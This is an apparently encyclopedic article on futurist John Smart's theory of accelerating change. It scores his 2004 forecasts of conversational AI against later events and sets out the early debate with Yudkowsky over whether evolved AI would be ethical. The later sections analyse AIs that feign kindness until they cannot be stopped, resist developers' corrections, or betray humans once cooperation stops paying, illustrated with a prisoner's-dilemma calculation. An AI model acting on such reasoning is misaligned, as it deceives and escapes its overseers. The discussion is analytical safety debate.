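# John Smart and the Acceleration Studies Foundation on how AI would develop and whether it would be friendly

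## The foundation and its theory of change, 1999 to 2008

John Smart is a futurist who has worked since 1999 on the idea of accelerating change, the claim that complexity and technology have developed at an increasing rate over cosmic and human history. In 2003 he founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a small US nonprofit, to study that claim and teach people about it. This work produced several forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), including that people would operate computers by talking to them and that advanced AI would tend to be more ethical than humans. In the same years another small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, argued that AI would be good for people only if its designers deliberately made it so. Both groups spoke of a coming "singularity" but meant rather different things by it.

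### From a website to a research community

Smart came to the subject partly through biology. He studied physiology and medicine at the University of California, San Diego, where, according to AbeBooks' *John Smart*, he learned systems thinking from James Grier Miller, a pioneer of living systems theory, which treats cells, organisms, organizations and societies as systems of one general kind. Smart's later work similarly applies ideas about organisms to much larger things.

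In 1999 Smart started a website, Singularity Watch. Edge's profile *John Smart* describes it as the first site to explore the accelerating pace of change across all disciplines. A newsletter and a network of monthly discussion groups followed in 2001. The nonprofit began in 2003 as the Institute for Accelerating Change, and that July it announced a conference at Stanford University for 24 speakers and 250 attendees. In the press release, which Nanotechnology Now published as *Accelerating Change* (2003), Smart called accelerating change a fact and complained that "not enough people understand what an enormous fact it is".

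All three of these conferences took place at Stanford, and the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change* gives their titles and dates. The first, "Exploring the Future of Accelerating Change", was in September 2003. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the idea, gave the keynote, and the organizers booked a biologist and a philosopher to criticize him. The second, "Physical Space, Virtual Space, and Interface", was in November 2004 and dealt with the meeting of physical and virtual worlds. The last, "Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Amplification", was in September 2005 and covered both making machines smarter and using machines to make people smarter. Doug Engelbart, a pioneer of the second approach, spoke there.

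The conferences stopped after 2005. The Acceleration Studies Foundation says on its archival website that other groups had taken up the work, and mentions the Singularity Summit, a conference series that began in 2006. Smart's group spent 2006 and 2007 on a 20-year forecast of virtual worlds and augmented reality, then returned to research. In 2008 it started Evo-Devo Universe, a community of scholars that held its founding conference in Paris that October. The community's discussion list now has about 120 people. The community renamed itself the Evo-Devo Institute in 2024, and the foundation now describes itself as the institute's research subsidiary.

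### The 2001 essay

Smart (2001) set out his starting point in *What is the Singularity?*, two years before the nonprofit existed. He defined the singularity as the time when self-organizing technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous" from the perspective of present-day biological humans. He put it 20 to 140 years ahead, between 2021 and 2141, because the theorists and futurists he had read disagreed with one another. Such a wide range is hard to get wrong, and only its first five years have passed as of 2026.

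Smart expected the shrinking of circuits on computer chips to reach a physical limit around 2010, but he thought such limits "astonishingly irrelevant" to the larger trend. Populations crash when they exhaust their resources, but he argued that information processing can move to a new material or technique when it reaches the limit of an old one. Computing had moved from mechanical parts to electromechanical ones, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Smart saw the same pattern on a far longer scale, from atoms and molecules through genes, neurons and shared ideas to technology, with each new platform needing less space, time, energy and matter for a given computation.

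This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the end of one chip technology must end progress in computing. It is a weaker argument that progress will continue, because past moves to new technologies don't guarantee another. Smart considered some contrary evidence in 2005, when he reviewed a paper by Jonathan Huebner on a possible worldwide decline in innovation (Acceleration Studies Foundation, *Articles and Books*). Accepting the historical acceleration also doesn't settle where it leads. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) found that very simple mathematical functions describe the growth of complexity on Earth over a few billion years surprisingly well, but he saw more reason to expect a turning point followed by a long slowdown than the explosive takeoff that Kurzweil predicted.

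In the essay, Smart rejected the view that events after the singularity must be incomprehensible to existing humans. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that biological humans would not meaningfully understand the computer-driven world unless they changed into something more than human. The apparent conflict is resolved if the broad course of events is predictable but the details are not. Smart later developed roughly that theory.

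### Evolution and development

The theory is named after evolutionary developmental biology ("evo-devo"), which studies how the growth of embryos and the evolution of species affect each other. A central discovery of the field, biologist Cliff Tabin explains in NOVA's *What Is Evo Devo?*, is that all animals share the same basic set of genes for building their bodies. A fly and a person differ largely in where, how and for how long those genes switch on.

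Smart drew a more general lesson, and identical twins are his best illustration of it. Their fingerprints and brain wiring differ despite their shared genes, yet they look alike, mature at about the same rate and tend to have similar lifespans. Ask Dr. Universe (2020) attributes the different fingerprints to a mixture of genes and environment, and mostly to how each person's skin grows before birth. We can predict that an unborn child will grow, reach puberty, age and die, in that order, but not what the child's fingerprints will look like.

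Smart calls the unpredictable part of change evolution and the predictable part development. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, his chapter in NASA's 2009 essay collection *Cosmos and Culture*, he defined evolutionary processes as random within limits, creative and divergent, which means they produce variety. Developmental processes have a direction and converge on the same outcomes, so someone with the right data or theory can predict them statistically. Evolutionary development is the view that every complex system changes in both ways at once.

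Smart used "evolution" more narrowly than biologists, who normally count natural selection as part of evolution, often the main part. He used the word only for the production of variety, and held that selection happens when variety and development interact. Readers who miss this distinction will misread much of what he wrote about AI.

He also suggested that about 95 percent of what goes on in a complex system is evolutionary and about 5 percent developmental. One of his examples was a slime mold with some 13,000 genes, of which perhaps 2 to 3 percent (260 to 390) belong to the toolkit that directs its development. He admitted that he did not know why the rule should hold. If it does, it explains why predictable trends in society and technology are so hard to find, since the few regular processes are obscured by many irregular ones. The rule also makes the theory harder to test, because a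 failed forecast can always be assigned to the 95 percent.

### From twins to technology and the universe

Smart first used convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently arrive at the same solution, to extend his argument from embryos to computers. Eyes, jointed limbs and streamlined fins are standard examples. A streamlined fin may first appear by chance, but it helps any animal that needs to swim fast, because water behaves the same way everywhere. The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris had argued that if life began again on a second Earth, many such forms would reappear. Smart added intelligence, culture and technology to the list. He described five platforms that he expected to emerge in order in any universe like ours: physics, chemistry, life, society and technology. The last included computers inspired by biology and eventually "postbiological" life.

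On this view, the arrival of machine intelligence resembles puberty. Its timing and details may vary, but it is a normal part of growth that people can only partly control. The foundation expresses this view on its site, where it describes the human task as understanding the process and guiding it toward humane ends.

Smart also thought that the trend toward smaller, denser and more efficient computing, which he called "STEM compression" (for space, time, energy and matter), would end in something like a black hole. He combined this with the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that universes reproduce through black holes and pass on slightly altered physical constants. Like a few earlier writers, Smart added that advanced civilizations would play some part in this reproduction. Evo Devo Universe still uses the comparison with twins to explain how two universes with identical constants would differ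 in their details but share a broad timetable.

Smart was franker about how much of this was science than his 2003 press release suggests. *Evo Devo Universe?* (Smart 2009) leaves the hyphen out of "evo devo" to separate his speculative philosophy from what he called the legitimate science of evo-devo biology. In the NASA chapter he warned that each step of the argument was more speculative than the one before, and that theories giving life a built-in place in the universe come "more from ignorance and assumption than from knowledge". The Acceleration Studies Foundation names STEM compression and "evo-devo dynamics" among the processes that seem to drive and stabilize acceleration, but says that science has yet to validate them. Elsewhere it acknowledges that full scientific acceptance may take several more generations.

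The theory is hard to validate because there is only one Earth and one universe to study, whereas a researcher studying twins can compare two runs of the same process across millions of pairs. For living things, convergent evolution is a partial substitute, and Smart pointed to computer simulations and Richard Lenski's long-running experiments on bacteria as possible tests. Early human history also helps a little, since people took up farming independently in several parts of the world. But modern computing grew up in a single connected civilization, so there is no second case to show which of its features had to happen. The theory therefore applies to AI only by analogy, and predictions drawn from it need their own evidence.

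### The Singularity Institute and the three schools

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Smart mentioned the nonprofit in his 2001 essay. The institute's central concept was Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed to have, and keep, goals that are good for humans. A system able to rewrite its own software could also alter its goals, so good behavior at first would guarantee little about how it behaved later.

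Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. He put Smart in one school and himself in another.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from the past | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
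| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond that point is unknowable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away rapidly to superintelligence, not necessarily along a smooth curve | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

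The philosopher David Chalmers cited this division in *The Singularity* (2010), an academic journal article. He also pointed readers to Smart's history of the idea and remarked that most of the discussion until then had taken place outside universities.

A simple calculation shows how the first school differs from the third. Suppose computers double in speed every two years. After four years they are four times as fast, and they never reach infinite speed. But if the computers do the research themselves, and each doubling halves the time to the next, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The infinite series (2 + 1 + ½ + ...) adds up to four years. Yudkowsky made this argument in a 1996 article and, as Chalmers notes, later marked the article obsolete. Physical limits would stop the series in any real case.

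By 2007 Yudkowsky preferred to compare the process to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off. If the average is one half, the reaction fizzles out, and a single improvement leads to a total of two, including itself. If the average is above one, the reaction grows until something physical stops it. Nobody can read this average off the historical curve, because human brains did the designing throughout that history.

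Smart fits his row of the table only loosely. He gave a window of 120 years and thought 95 percent of change unpredictable, so he did not believe in precise dates. He did not ignore the feedback loop either, since in a 2001 essay he credited Good's 1965 paper as perhaps the first clear published account of the singularity. But one of Yudkowsky's criticisms applies to him. Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict, and that anyone who extends today's trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. He expected the new minds to change the pace of progress. Smart extended his trends past their arrival, as far as black holes, because he thought developmental constraints bind every intelligence, however advanced, much as fluid dynamics binds every fish.

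The speed of the transition matters for safety. Vinge (2005), the science fiction writer who had popularized the term "singularity", discussed it at Smart's own conference. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrasted a "soft takeoff" lasting years with a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which might be beyond any rational planning. A soft takeoff gives people time to notice and correct a badly behaved system, so a foundation that teaches them what to expect is useful. In a hard takeoff the first system's goals have to be right beforehand, which is the argument for working on Friendly AI.

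Vinge himself suggested amplifying human intelligence so that researchers could keep up with events. He also passed on an objection he thought was fair from a friend, Mike Gannis, who argued that human brains carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history and that a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive.

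## The 2004 forecast of a conversational interface, and what happened

In Smart's theory, the broad course of technology is predictable, but most of its details are not. He nonetheless predicted many details in *Human Performance Enhancement in 2032*, a scenario he wrote in 2004 for a US Army Logistics Transformation Agency project on technology in 2032. The narrator, Lucas Hightower, a 22-year-old analyst in the Army Corps of Engineers, explains how people became so much more capable. Drugs, implants and genetic engineering had mostly disappointed. Nearly all the improvement had come from better software, above all "talkware", also called the conversational interface, which people operate by talking or writing to it in ordinary language.

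### How computers would learn to talk

Smart put his hopes in statistical natural language processing, which finds patterns in large collections of text, rather than in writing down rules of grammar and facts about the world, as many researchers had tried. The idea came from others, and he cited a 1999 textbook on it. Hightower explains that computers needed a very large record of what people say to one another in common situations, and enough computing power to search it for patterns, but "never needed to understand the words they used". The first systems answered clumsily. Then millions of people began talking to their phones, cars and houses, praising good answers and criticizing bad ones, and this feedback weeded out bad responses until the answers made sense.

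A simpler technology, spelling correction in search engines, already worked in much this way. At the foundation's 2005 conference, Marti Hearst, a Berkeley professor who advised Yahoo on search, described how it can be done without a complete dictionary. According to *Progress in Search* (Rodriguez, 2005), the software matches a terrible misspelling to a slightly better one that other users have typed, then to a better one still, until it reaches the right word. It doesn't use the word's meaning. The method works only because there are so many queries to match against and because correct spellings outnumber the mistakes.

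Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, fit Smart's outline well. A developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of human writing. People then rate its answers, and further training favors the kind they prefer. Most of this feedback came from paid raters and less from public complaints, but the principle is the same.

But the outline leaves out the hard part, which is handling requests that nobody has made before. Software that only looked up the most common patterns in a record would struggle with them. Neural networks, which adjust billions of internal numbers during training, turned out to cope with them. Smart didn't mention neural networks in his account of talkware, though elsewhere in the scenario he praised computing inspired by biology. People still argue about whether language models understand words. A safer version of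 his claim is that nobody had to work out what understanding is before building a machine that converses.

Even so, Smart had a better idea of the method than one of the specialists at his own conference. In a debate with Hearst, Ron Kaplan, who directed natural language research at the Palo Alto Research Center, said a conversational system would need accurate speech recognition, robust grammatical analysis, inference and "ontologies" (organized sets of concepts and their relationships), among other parts. One of his examples was "The fish seemed ready to eat", which could describe a hungry fish or a cooked one. A language model usually resolves such ambiguities from the surrounding text, without a separate grammar module or ontology. Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation hedged, however. Its program for the debate, in *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), listed better ontologies among the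 forces that would help, alongside statistics and faster computers.

### How far to trust the dates

The scenario is fiction, and Hightower sounds certain about everything because he is a character recalling his own past. Smart attached no probabilities, so we can't tell which dates he believed and which he added for the story. In the same story, the Army starts using explosives to stop the world's large forest fires in 2019, and a man named Clive Ramanja shows in 2023 that the physics of the universe makes computing accelerate. Neither event happened, so it would be unfair to credit Smart for talkware without also counting these misses.

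Smart also kept editing the text. The surviving copy has a copyright line of 2004 to 2016, and he described his changes as very minor, mostly new names for the same software agents. At least one change went beyond renaming, since Hightower mentions a research community "started in 2008". A review from March 2005, *Two Different Government Views of the Future* (2005), quotes an early version. In that version, human-made super-viruses turn out "way less dangerous" than people feared, while the surviving copy has "significantly less dangerous". The other quotations match the surviving copy about as closely, but none of them concerns talking computers. The reviewer's main complaint was that Smart dismissed every way of enhancing people except information technology.

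Smart and his foundation made similar forecasts elsewhere. The 2005 debate was about whether a first conversational interface could arrive by 2015, and Rodriguez copied part of the program into her notes that September. In May 2006 Smart told an interviewer that natural spoken conversation with computers would come "sometime between 2012 and 2019", according to Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*. The evidence for the general timing therefore does not depend on the edited scenario, but the exact figures for 2015 and 2017 do.

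| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan: computers converse at the level of an eight-year-old | 2010 | Siri came to the iPhone in 2011 and handled short commands |
| Hearst: a "pretty good desktop assistant" | About 2010 | The same |
| Smart's scenario: a "Google Avatar OS" lets people get things done by talking | 2015 | Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 and Google announced its Assistant in 2016, but neither was an operating system |
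| Smart's scenario: talking to a computer feels natural, though the assistant is slow-witted | 2017 | ChatGPT, in November 2022, as a text service |
| Smart's interview: natural conversation by voice | 2012 to 2019 | ChatGPT gained a voice in 2023 |

Smart's forecast for 2015 was nearly right for simple tasks. In *I/O* (2016), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the closest real counterpart to the Avatar OS, about a year after Smart's date. By 2021 Siri could read out messages, translate, order a pizza and tell users who was at the front door, and Alexa could connect to thousands of outside services, according to Cambridge University Press' *Talking to machines* (2021). But these assistants mostly carried out commands, and some still do it badly. The technology writer John Battelle complained in *Finally, Voice Interfaces For The Home (Predictions 2026, #6)* that his Google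 Home failed at anything "even slightly complicated".

Natural conversation came about five years later than in Smart's scenario. He was less overoptimistic than Kaplan, who was about twelve years too early if we take ChatGPT as the first system to pass his test. Smart also underestimated how capable the systems would be. He expected a simple "pidgin" at first, and said in 2006 that "we won't think of them as smart". ChatGPT wrote fluent prose at launch, and few people in 2026 would call the best language models slow-witted.

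### The eight-word query

Smart's most exact forecast was about the length of Google searches. In the scenario, the average query grows from 2.4 words in 2004 to eight words, mostly spoken, in 2017. The foundation's 2005 program gives the likely reasoning. Average query length had roughly doubled in seven years, from 1.3 words on AltaVista, an earlier search engine, in 1998 to 2.7 on Google in 2005. The foundation therefore asked what might produce averages of 5.4 words in 2012 and 10.8 in 2019. The same curve gives about 7.3 words for 2015 (2.7 × 2^(10/7)), and the foundation suggested that seven-word queries might be common by then. Such queries would be half as long as the average spoken sentence, which has fourteen words by some estimates.

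The trend was weak evidence because it rested on two measurements from two different search engines, and query length soon levelled off. Semrush, a marketing software company, found an average of 4.0 words in traditional Google searches and 7.22 in AI Mode, the conversational search that Google launched in the United States in 2025. Google reported a larger gap in 2026, with the average AI Mode search three times as long as a traditional one. On either figure, queries reached about the forecast length about eight years late and in a separate product. Talk Android's *One Year of AI Mode* (2026) reported that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026.

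Ordinary searches have also started to get longer. In Google Ads data that Search Engine Land published, queries of one or two words fell from 42 to 24 percent of impressions between January 2025 and August 2026, while queries of three or four words rose from 33 to 48 percent. Queries of four words or fewer still made up almost three quarters of impressions.

Fred Mailhot, a computational linguist at the search company Ask.com, told The American Scholar's *Well, Hey There, Search* that search engines had taught people to type strings of nouns instead of well-formed questions. This may explain why the trend stalled. Longer queries were a sensible sign of conversation, but Smart looked for them in search engines, where short queries worked well enough. People had little reason to write longer ones until a different kind of software could make use of them.

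### Speech, faces and manners

The "mostly spoken" part was less accurate. In May 2016 Google said that 20 percent of queries in its mobile app and on Android devices were spoken, though Search Engine Land's *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches* noted that a Google executive had given a figure of 25 percent for US Android searches in 2010. About half of all Google searches came from phones in 2016, according to TechRadar's *Google IO by the numbers*, so perhaps a tenth of all searches were spoken. A decade later, Google put the share of US searches using voice or images at a little more than one in six, according to Developments Today's *Google's AI search layer is becoming a behavior shift*.

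Smart also expected talking software to have a face. His avatars, or simulated people, would frown until they understood a request, smile when the user smiled and speak faster when the user looked bored. He reasoned that a visual channel alongside the words makes communication more efficient, which is why people prefer to meet in person for many tasks. The most popular chatbots nonetheless began as plain text boxes, and most people use them without an avatar.

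Julian's 2025 essay *The case against conversational interfaces* helps explain why conversation hasn't taken over the rest of computing. Julian argued that natural language is a slow way to put information into a machine. People speak at about 150 words per minute and type at about 60, or 36 on a phone, but a button or keyboard shortcut needs no words. By his estimate, asking aloud for the weather takes ten times as long as tapping the weather app. Better AI doesn't fix this, because the delay comes from the time people take to speak or type.

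The argument works well for small, frequent commands that already have a button. It is weaker when there is no button for what someone wants, and Julian accepted this. He had outlined the essay itself by talking to ChatGPT while walking around for an hour. He concluded that conversation should complement other interfaces, with an AI in the operating system that takes spoken commands across every program. That is fairly close to the Avatar OS without the avatar. He also wondered whether ChatGPT should watch his facial expressions through a camera, which was Smart's idea in 2004. He and Smart mainly disagree about how much of computing people will do by talking. Smart imagined people talking to their ovens and bathrooms, and Julian's objection is strongest for those uses.

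Smart also forecast a social benefit. Hightower says that talkware helps people speak to each other in "increasingly civil yet honest ways", by suggesting language that makes up for their intolerance and failures of expression. Young people mock it as a new political correctness. Chatbots will soften an angry email on request, but they can also sharpen one, and the existence of the tool doesn't show that people have become more civil. Smart proposed no way to measure this, so it is more a hope than a forecast anyone can score. His foundation's 2005 program was more cautious, and warned that people might trust the advice of early systems too much.

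### Digital twins and the valuecosm

Smart began writing about "digital twins" in 2003. He meant personal software agents that model their users' preferences and act for them, whereas engineers use the phrase for computer models of physical things such as jet engines. The twin learns from conversation, corrections and, for willing users, "lifelogs", which are continuous recordings of their lives. Smart thought the model would improve quickly because human behavior is so repetitive. Hightower's twin finishes his sentences and searches the internet around the clock for possible contracts. It also coaches him. People tell their twins their goals in moments of resolve, then behave like "undisciplined kids" while the twins patiently push them back toward those goals.

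That last detail leaves the designer with a hard choice between following a person's behavior and following their stated goals. Someone may sincerely want to read more and still spend every evening watching videos. Software that learns only from behavior will offer more videos, while software that follows stated goals may annoy them with constant reminders to read. Smart clearly preferred the goals, but he didn't explain how the twin would detect when a person had really changed their mind.

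His dates for the twin were too early. In 2006 he expected that sometime after 2016 an avatar would whisper forgotten words in his ear, handle simple scheduling and screen strangers for him. In September 2014 he said that within five years many people could have twins that made decisions and held conversations for them, and that might even console relatives after the user's death, according to *'Digital twins' will make decisions for us* (2014). In *Your Digital Twin*, an abstract from around the end of that year, Smart was a little more modest. He forecast that by the end of the decade agents with "crude statistical models of our values" would be able to advise people on what to read, watch, buy and even vote for.

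By 2019 recommendation systems had statistical models of what people liked to watch and buy, but they served the interests of the companies that ran them. AI assistants can now remember their users and carry out tasks, which covers much of the 2006 list. Trusted agents that know their users' values and bargain for them are still not common, and Smart (2025) expected personal AIs to stay weak and little used for at least another decade.

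Smart thought the twins would together create a "valuecosm", which he defined as "all the data and systems we use to chart our preference landscapes", covering the goals and choices that people share publicly or privately. In Hightower's logistics example, a manager of remote-controlled vehicles wants to buy fewer of one part and more of a maintenance service. The valuecosm estimates who will object and how strongly, how much the change will hurt the part's supplier, and what the supplier might offer to keep the business. Each side's twin can then handle the first round of negotiation.

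Smart named Wikipedia, open-source software, social networks and consumer ratings as early steps toward the valuecosm, and thought a talking interface was the last major missing piece. That interface has arrived, but as of 2026 nothing like the valuecosm exists as a shared network. One obstacle is that the supplier has an incentive to exaggerate its losses if that wins a better deal. Records of past choices are harder to fake than statements, but people would have to share them, and honest disclosure can weaken their bargaining position.

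Smart did see dangers. Radical groups could find one another faster, so the valuecosm needs a lot of oversight, and the government recalls avatars that incite hatred. When a choice might mean dying for one's country or family, a good avatar stays silent and leaves the decision to its user. But Hightower reports that most people see little danger of such machines replacing them, because the machines model human preferences and improve only through continual training by humans. The Singularity Institute would not have found this reassuring, because a system can model people's preferences accurately without having the goal of satisfying them.

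## The early case for ethical AI through evolution, and the Singularity Institute's reply

Smart expected advanced AI to develop through learning and selection, much as animals did, and he thought it would be ethical. Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) had already argued against most of the steps in that reasoning. It came out two years before the talk in which Smart sketched his view, so it was not a reply, but it is the fullest early statement of the Singularity Institute's case that good behavior needs deliberate work.

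### From learning machines to ethical ones

Smart gave the talk in May 2003 to about 30 people in a student residence at Stanford. One of them, Chou (2003), published his notes in *Understanding the Singularity*, adding passages from Smart's website. Smart thought biotechnology would be slow to change people, because society would restrict it and nobody understood most of our roughly 30,000 genes. He expected computing to move faster because engineers had begun to let software do the designing. In evolutionary computation, a program generates many candidate solutions, tests them, and keeps and varies the best ones. Smart said such a system could try millions of possibilities, ten million times faster than humans. His example was a winged robot on a pole that was flying after three hours.

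Smart's timetable ran to about 2060. From 2050, machines would increasingly supply, repair and direct themselves, through processes "increasingly opaque to top down human observers". He expected safety and oversight to be a central concern by then, but he expected the machines to correct their own mistakes rapidly. The autonomous AI of 2060 would be "highly ethically constrained". It would help people copy their minds into machines, through a process that would be reversible, at least at first.

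Chou's notes don't explain what would constrain it. They give only the titles of Smart's slides on interdependence and immunity, which he treated as properties of systems in general. An essay of his from the same year, *Considering the Singularity*, dealt with the growing autonomy and intelligence of computers, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation. Together with his theory that evolution converges on useful solutions, the slides suggest an argument in four steps:

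1. People will grow advanced AI through learning and selection more than they will design it.
2. Selection favors systems that are intelligent, that depend on one another and that can protect themselves.
3. Systems that depend on one another develop ethics, because cheats and bullies do badly when everyone needs partners.
4. An AI that learns better than people will therefore become more ethical than people.

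The prediction about learning has held up well, although developers of language models mostly train a single network rather than breed a population of competing ones. Yudkowsky's guess was less accurate. He said that his theory of AI was not based on neural networks, and he imagined a program that understood its own code well enough to rewrite it. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". But his arguments about where a machine's motives would come from don't depend much on how the machine works. The institute was still making a similar case in 2010, in Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman's paper *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*.

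### What selection rewards

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a population of AIs that mutate at random and compete at chess. These AIs would have no need to want to survive and reproduce, as people tend to assume anything that evolves will, because nothing threatens them except losing. They would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns but not their own memory. Any other goals they started with, such as helping people, would wear away because they don't help win games, leaving only the goal of winning at chess. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power this crude method might even produce a superintelligence. He thought it probably wouldn't be friendly, but admitted he didn't know what it would be.

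Selection keeps the traits that a test measures and tends to lose the rest. It favors interdependence only where success depends on having partners, and a chess program can win without them. Developers could choose better tests, including tests of kindness, but then the ethics would come from the people who wrote the tests, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Smart's.

Tests of kindness could also reward AIs that only pretend to be kind, because an AI that has acquired bad goals and understands its situation has a reason to act friendly until nobody can stop it. As a partial remedy, Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that would record every input to the AI's computer, so that researchers could later reconstruct any moment of its past and search for the point at which it decided to hide something. He expected only very large, well-funded projects to be able to afford this, and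 the search would need analysis tools that the AI had never touched. Smart expected the machines to become harder to inspect.

Selection for self-protection could also lead a machine to resist its developers' corrections, much as an immune system that fights off infections will reject a transplanted kidney that would save the patient's life.

Yudkowsky did allow for one fairly safe kind of evolution, which looks a bit like Smart's idea of immunity. If AIs were already friendly and understood their own code, they could check each new mutation for damage to their goals. He proposed a first check with a tenth of the available computing power and a second with all of it. If the second check caught something that the first had missed, the AIs should abandon the experiment. He thought that such a community could keep its goals intact through many generations. But the AIs have to be friendly at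 the start, so this method could preserve good goals but doesn't explain how a machine would get them.

### Human ethics as a special case

The best evidence that interdependence leads to ethics is that it seems to have done so in humans. Our ancestors lived in small groups, needed one another, and evolved friendship and a sense of fairness. Yudkowsky accepted that friendship is an evolved instinct but thought people drew the wrong conclusion from this history.

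Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human would feel an urge to hit back, because retaliation protected our ancestors from further attacks. A young AI without that history might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. An instinct such as retaliation has many parts that evolved to work together, and he wrote that such instincts don't appear in source code by themselves.

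He used this mainly to reassure people that an AI would not automatically be selfish or resentful, because evolution added those traits to human minds and a designer could leave them out. Mike Gannis made much the same point to Vinge about our violent inheritance. But compassion also evolved, so a designer could leave that out too, perhaps without noticing. And if developers bred AIs in competition with one another, they might produce AIs that were selfish "like a bacterium is selfish", in Yudkowsky's words, without the other instincts that limit selfishness in humans.

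Living in groups also gave humans some less admirable traits. Yudkowsky imagined four equally able candidates for tribal chief. One openly wants the perks. Another wants to serve the tribe and truthfully says she would do about as well as anyone else. A third wants the perks and lies about her abilities, but people are good at spotting liars. The winner wants to serve and honestly overrates himself, so he can make grand promises without lying. Over many generations, this favors people who believe flattering things about themselves. Even if interdependence reliably produces ethics, it may also produce self-deception.

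Smart could answer from his general theory that humans are not the only case. Cooperation has evolved many times, in animals as different as ants and wolves, much as streamlined fins have. This is a fair reason to expect machines that need one another to cooperate. But ants that cooperate within a colony often kill ants from neighboring colonies, and machines could likewise be very considerate toward one another while treating humans as outsiders.

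### When cooperation stops paying

Yudkowsky distinguished useful alliances from friendship that lasts even when it isn't useful. He argued that any intelligent being has a reason to get along with its approximate equals, whatever it ultimately wants, including an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or one that intends to exterminate humanity. Humans evolved some capacity for lasting friendship, partly because people prefer loyal friends to fair-weather ones, but an AI would need to get it from its programmers or from a similar social evolution. Yudkowsky also quoted Michael Butler's remark that Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* treats rough parity between the players as essential.

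The following calculation, which is not from Smart or Yudkowsky, shows why parity matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. Suppose that there is always the same chance, p, of another round, and that each player answers a single defection by defecting forever.

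A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3 + 3p + 3p² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − p). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection only 14.

The penalty works because a defector earns only 1 point in every later round. But if one player is strong enough to get rid of the other, take over its resources and earn x points per round alone, the condition for that player becomes p ≥ 2/(5 − x).

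| Points per round after defecting (x) | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary game) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 4/5 |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

With x = 3 and a 0.9 chance of another round, betrayal is worth 32 points and cooperation 30. The threat of losing its partner doesn't deter such a player, because it doesn't need the partner.

In the same model, if the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 points to 4, a player that could earn 3 alone will again cooperate when p is at least 1/2. A more complex civilization might well raise that reward. Whether Smart is right therefore depends on whether AI would gain more by working with people than without them, and for how long.

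Today's systems need people to make their chips and run their power stations, but Smart himself expected machines to need steadily less human support, and to supply and repair themselves in the 2050s. That is a serious problem for the argument that AI will be ethical because it depends on others. The machines might still depend on one another, but that would give them a reason to treat one another well, not people.

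Yudkowsky also mentioned an outcome between partnership and extermination, in which an AI "pensions us off" with 1 percent of the galaxy and keeps the rest. He thought this a decent result, though well short of what humanity could have had.

### Learning what is right, and how much time there is

Better learning should improve an AI's predictions of what people consider right, but not necessarily its goals. The same applies to Smart's digital twins. Yudkowsky distinguished between building an AI that can learn what is right and building one that wants to. He thought greater intelligence would help a lot with the learning, provided the AI wanted to learn.

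Like Smart, he hoped for an AI more ethical than its makers. He thought a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He and Smart disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that ethical without anyone designing it to be.

They also differed about how much time there would be. Selection takes many rounds, with failures along the way. Smart's timetable had a 20-year stage beginning in 2020, then a ten-year stage, and then shorter ones, so people would have decades to adapt before machines became fully autonomous. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid takeoff was most likely, and for planning purposes he assumed that an AI might reach superintelligence in weeks or hours. He argued that a plan for safe AI should allow for this even if it was unlikely, and shouldn't rely on a slow takeoff or on machines that need human partners. In the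 same way, an engineer should design a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, even though someone forecasting its revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic.

Yudkowsky later argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. The goals of the first such mind might then determine the future, and later rounds of selection would have little opportunity to improve them.

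One possible answer is that selection among machines could also be very fast. At the ten-million-fold speed Smart mentioned, a century of trial and error takes about five minutes. But people could hardly react once in that time, so the machines would adapt to one another rather than to us. So far, AI has improved over years and through many successive models, which is closer to Smart's picture than to a takeoff in hours or weeks.

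### Goertzel's universal attractors

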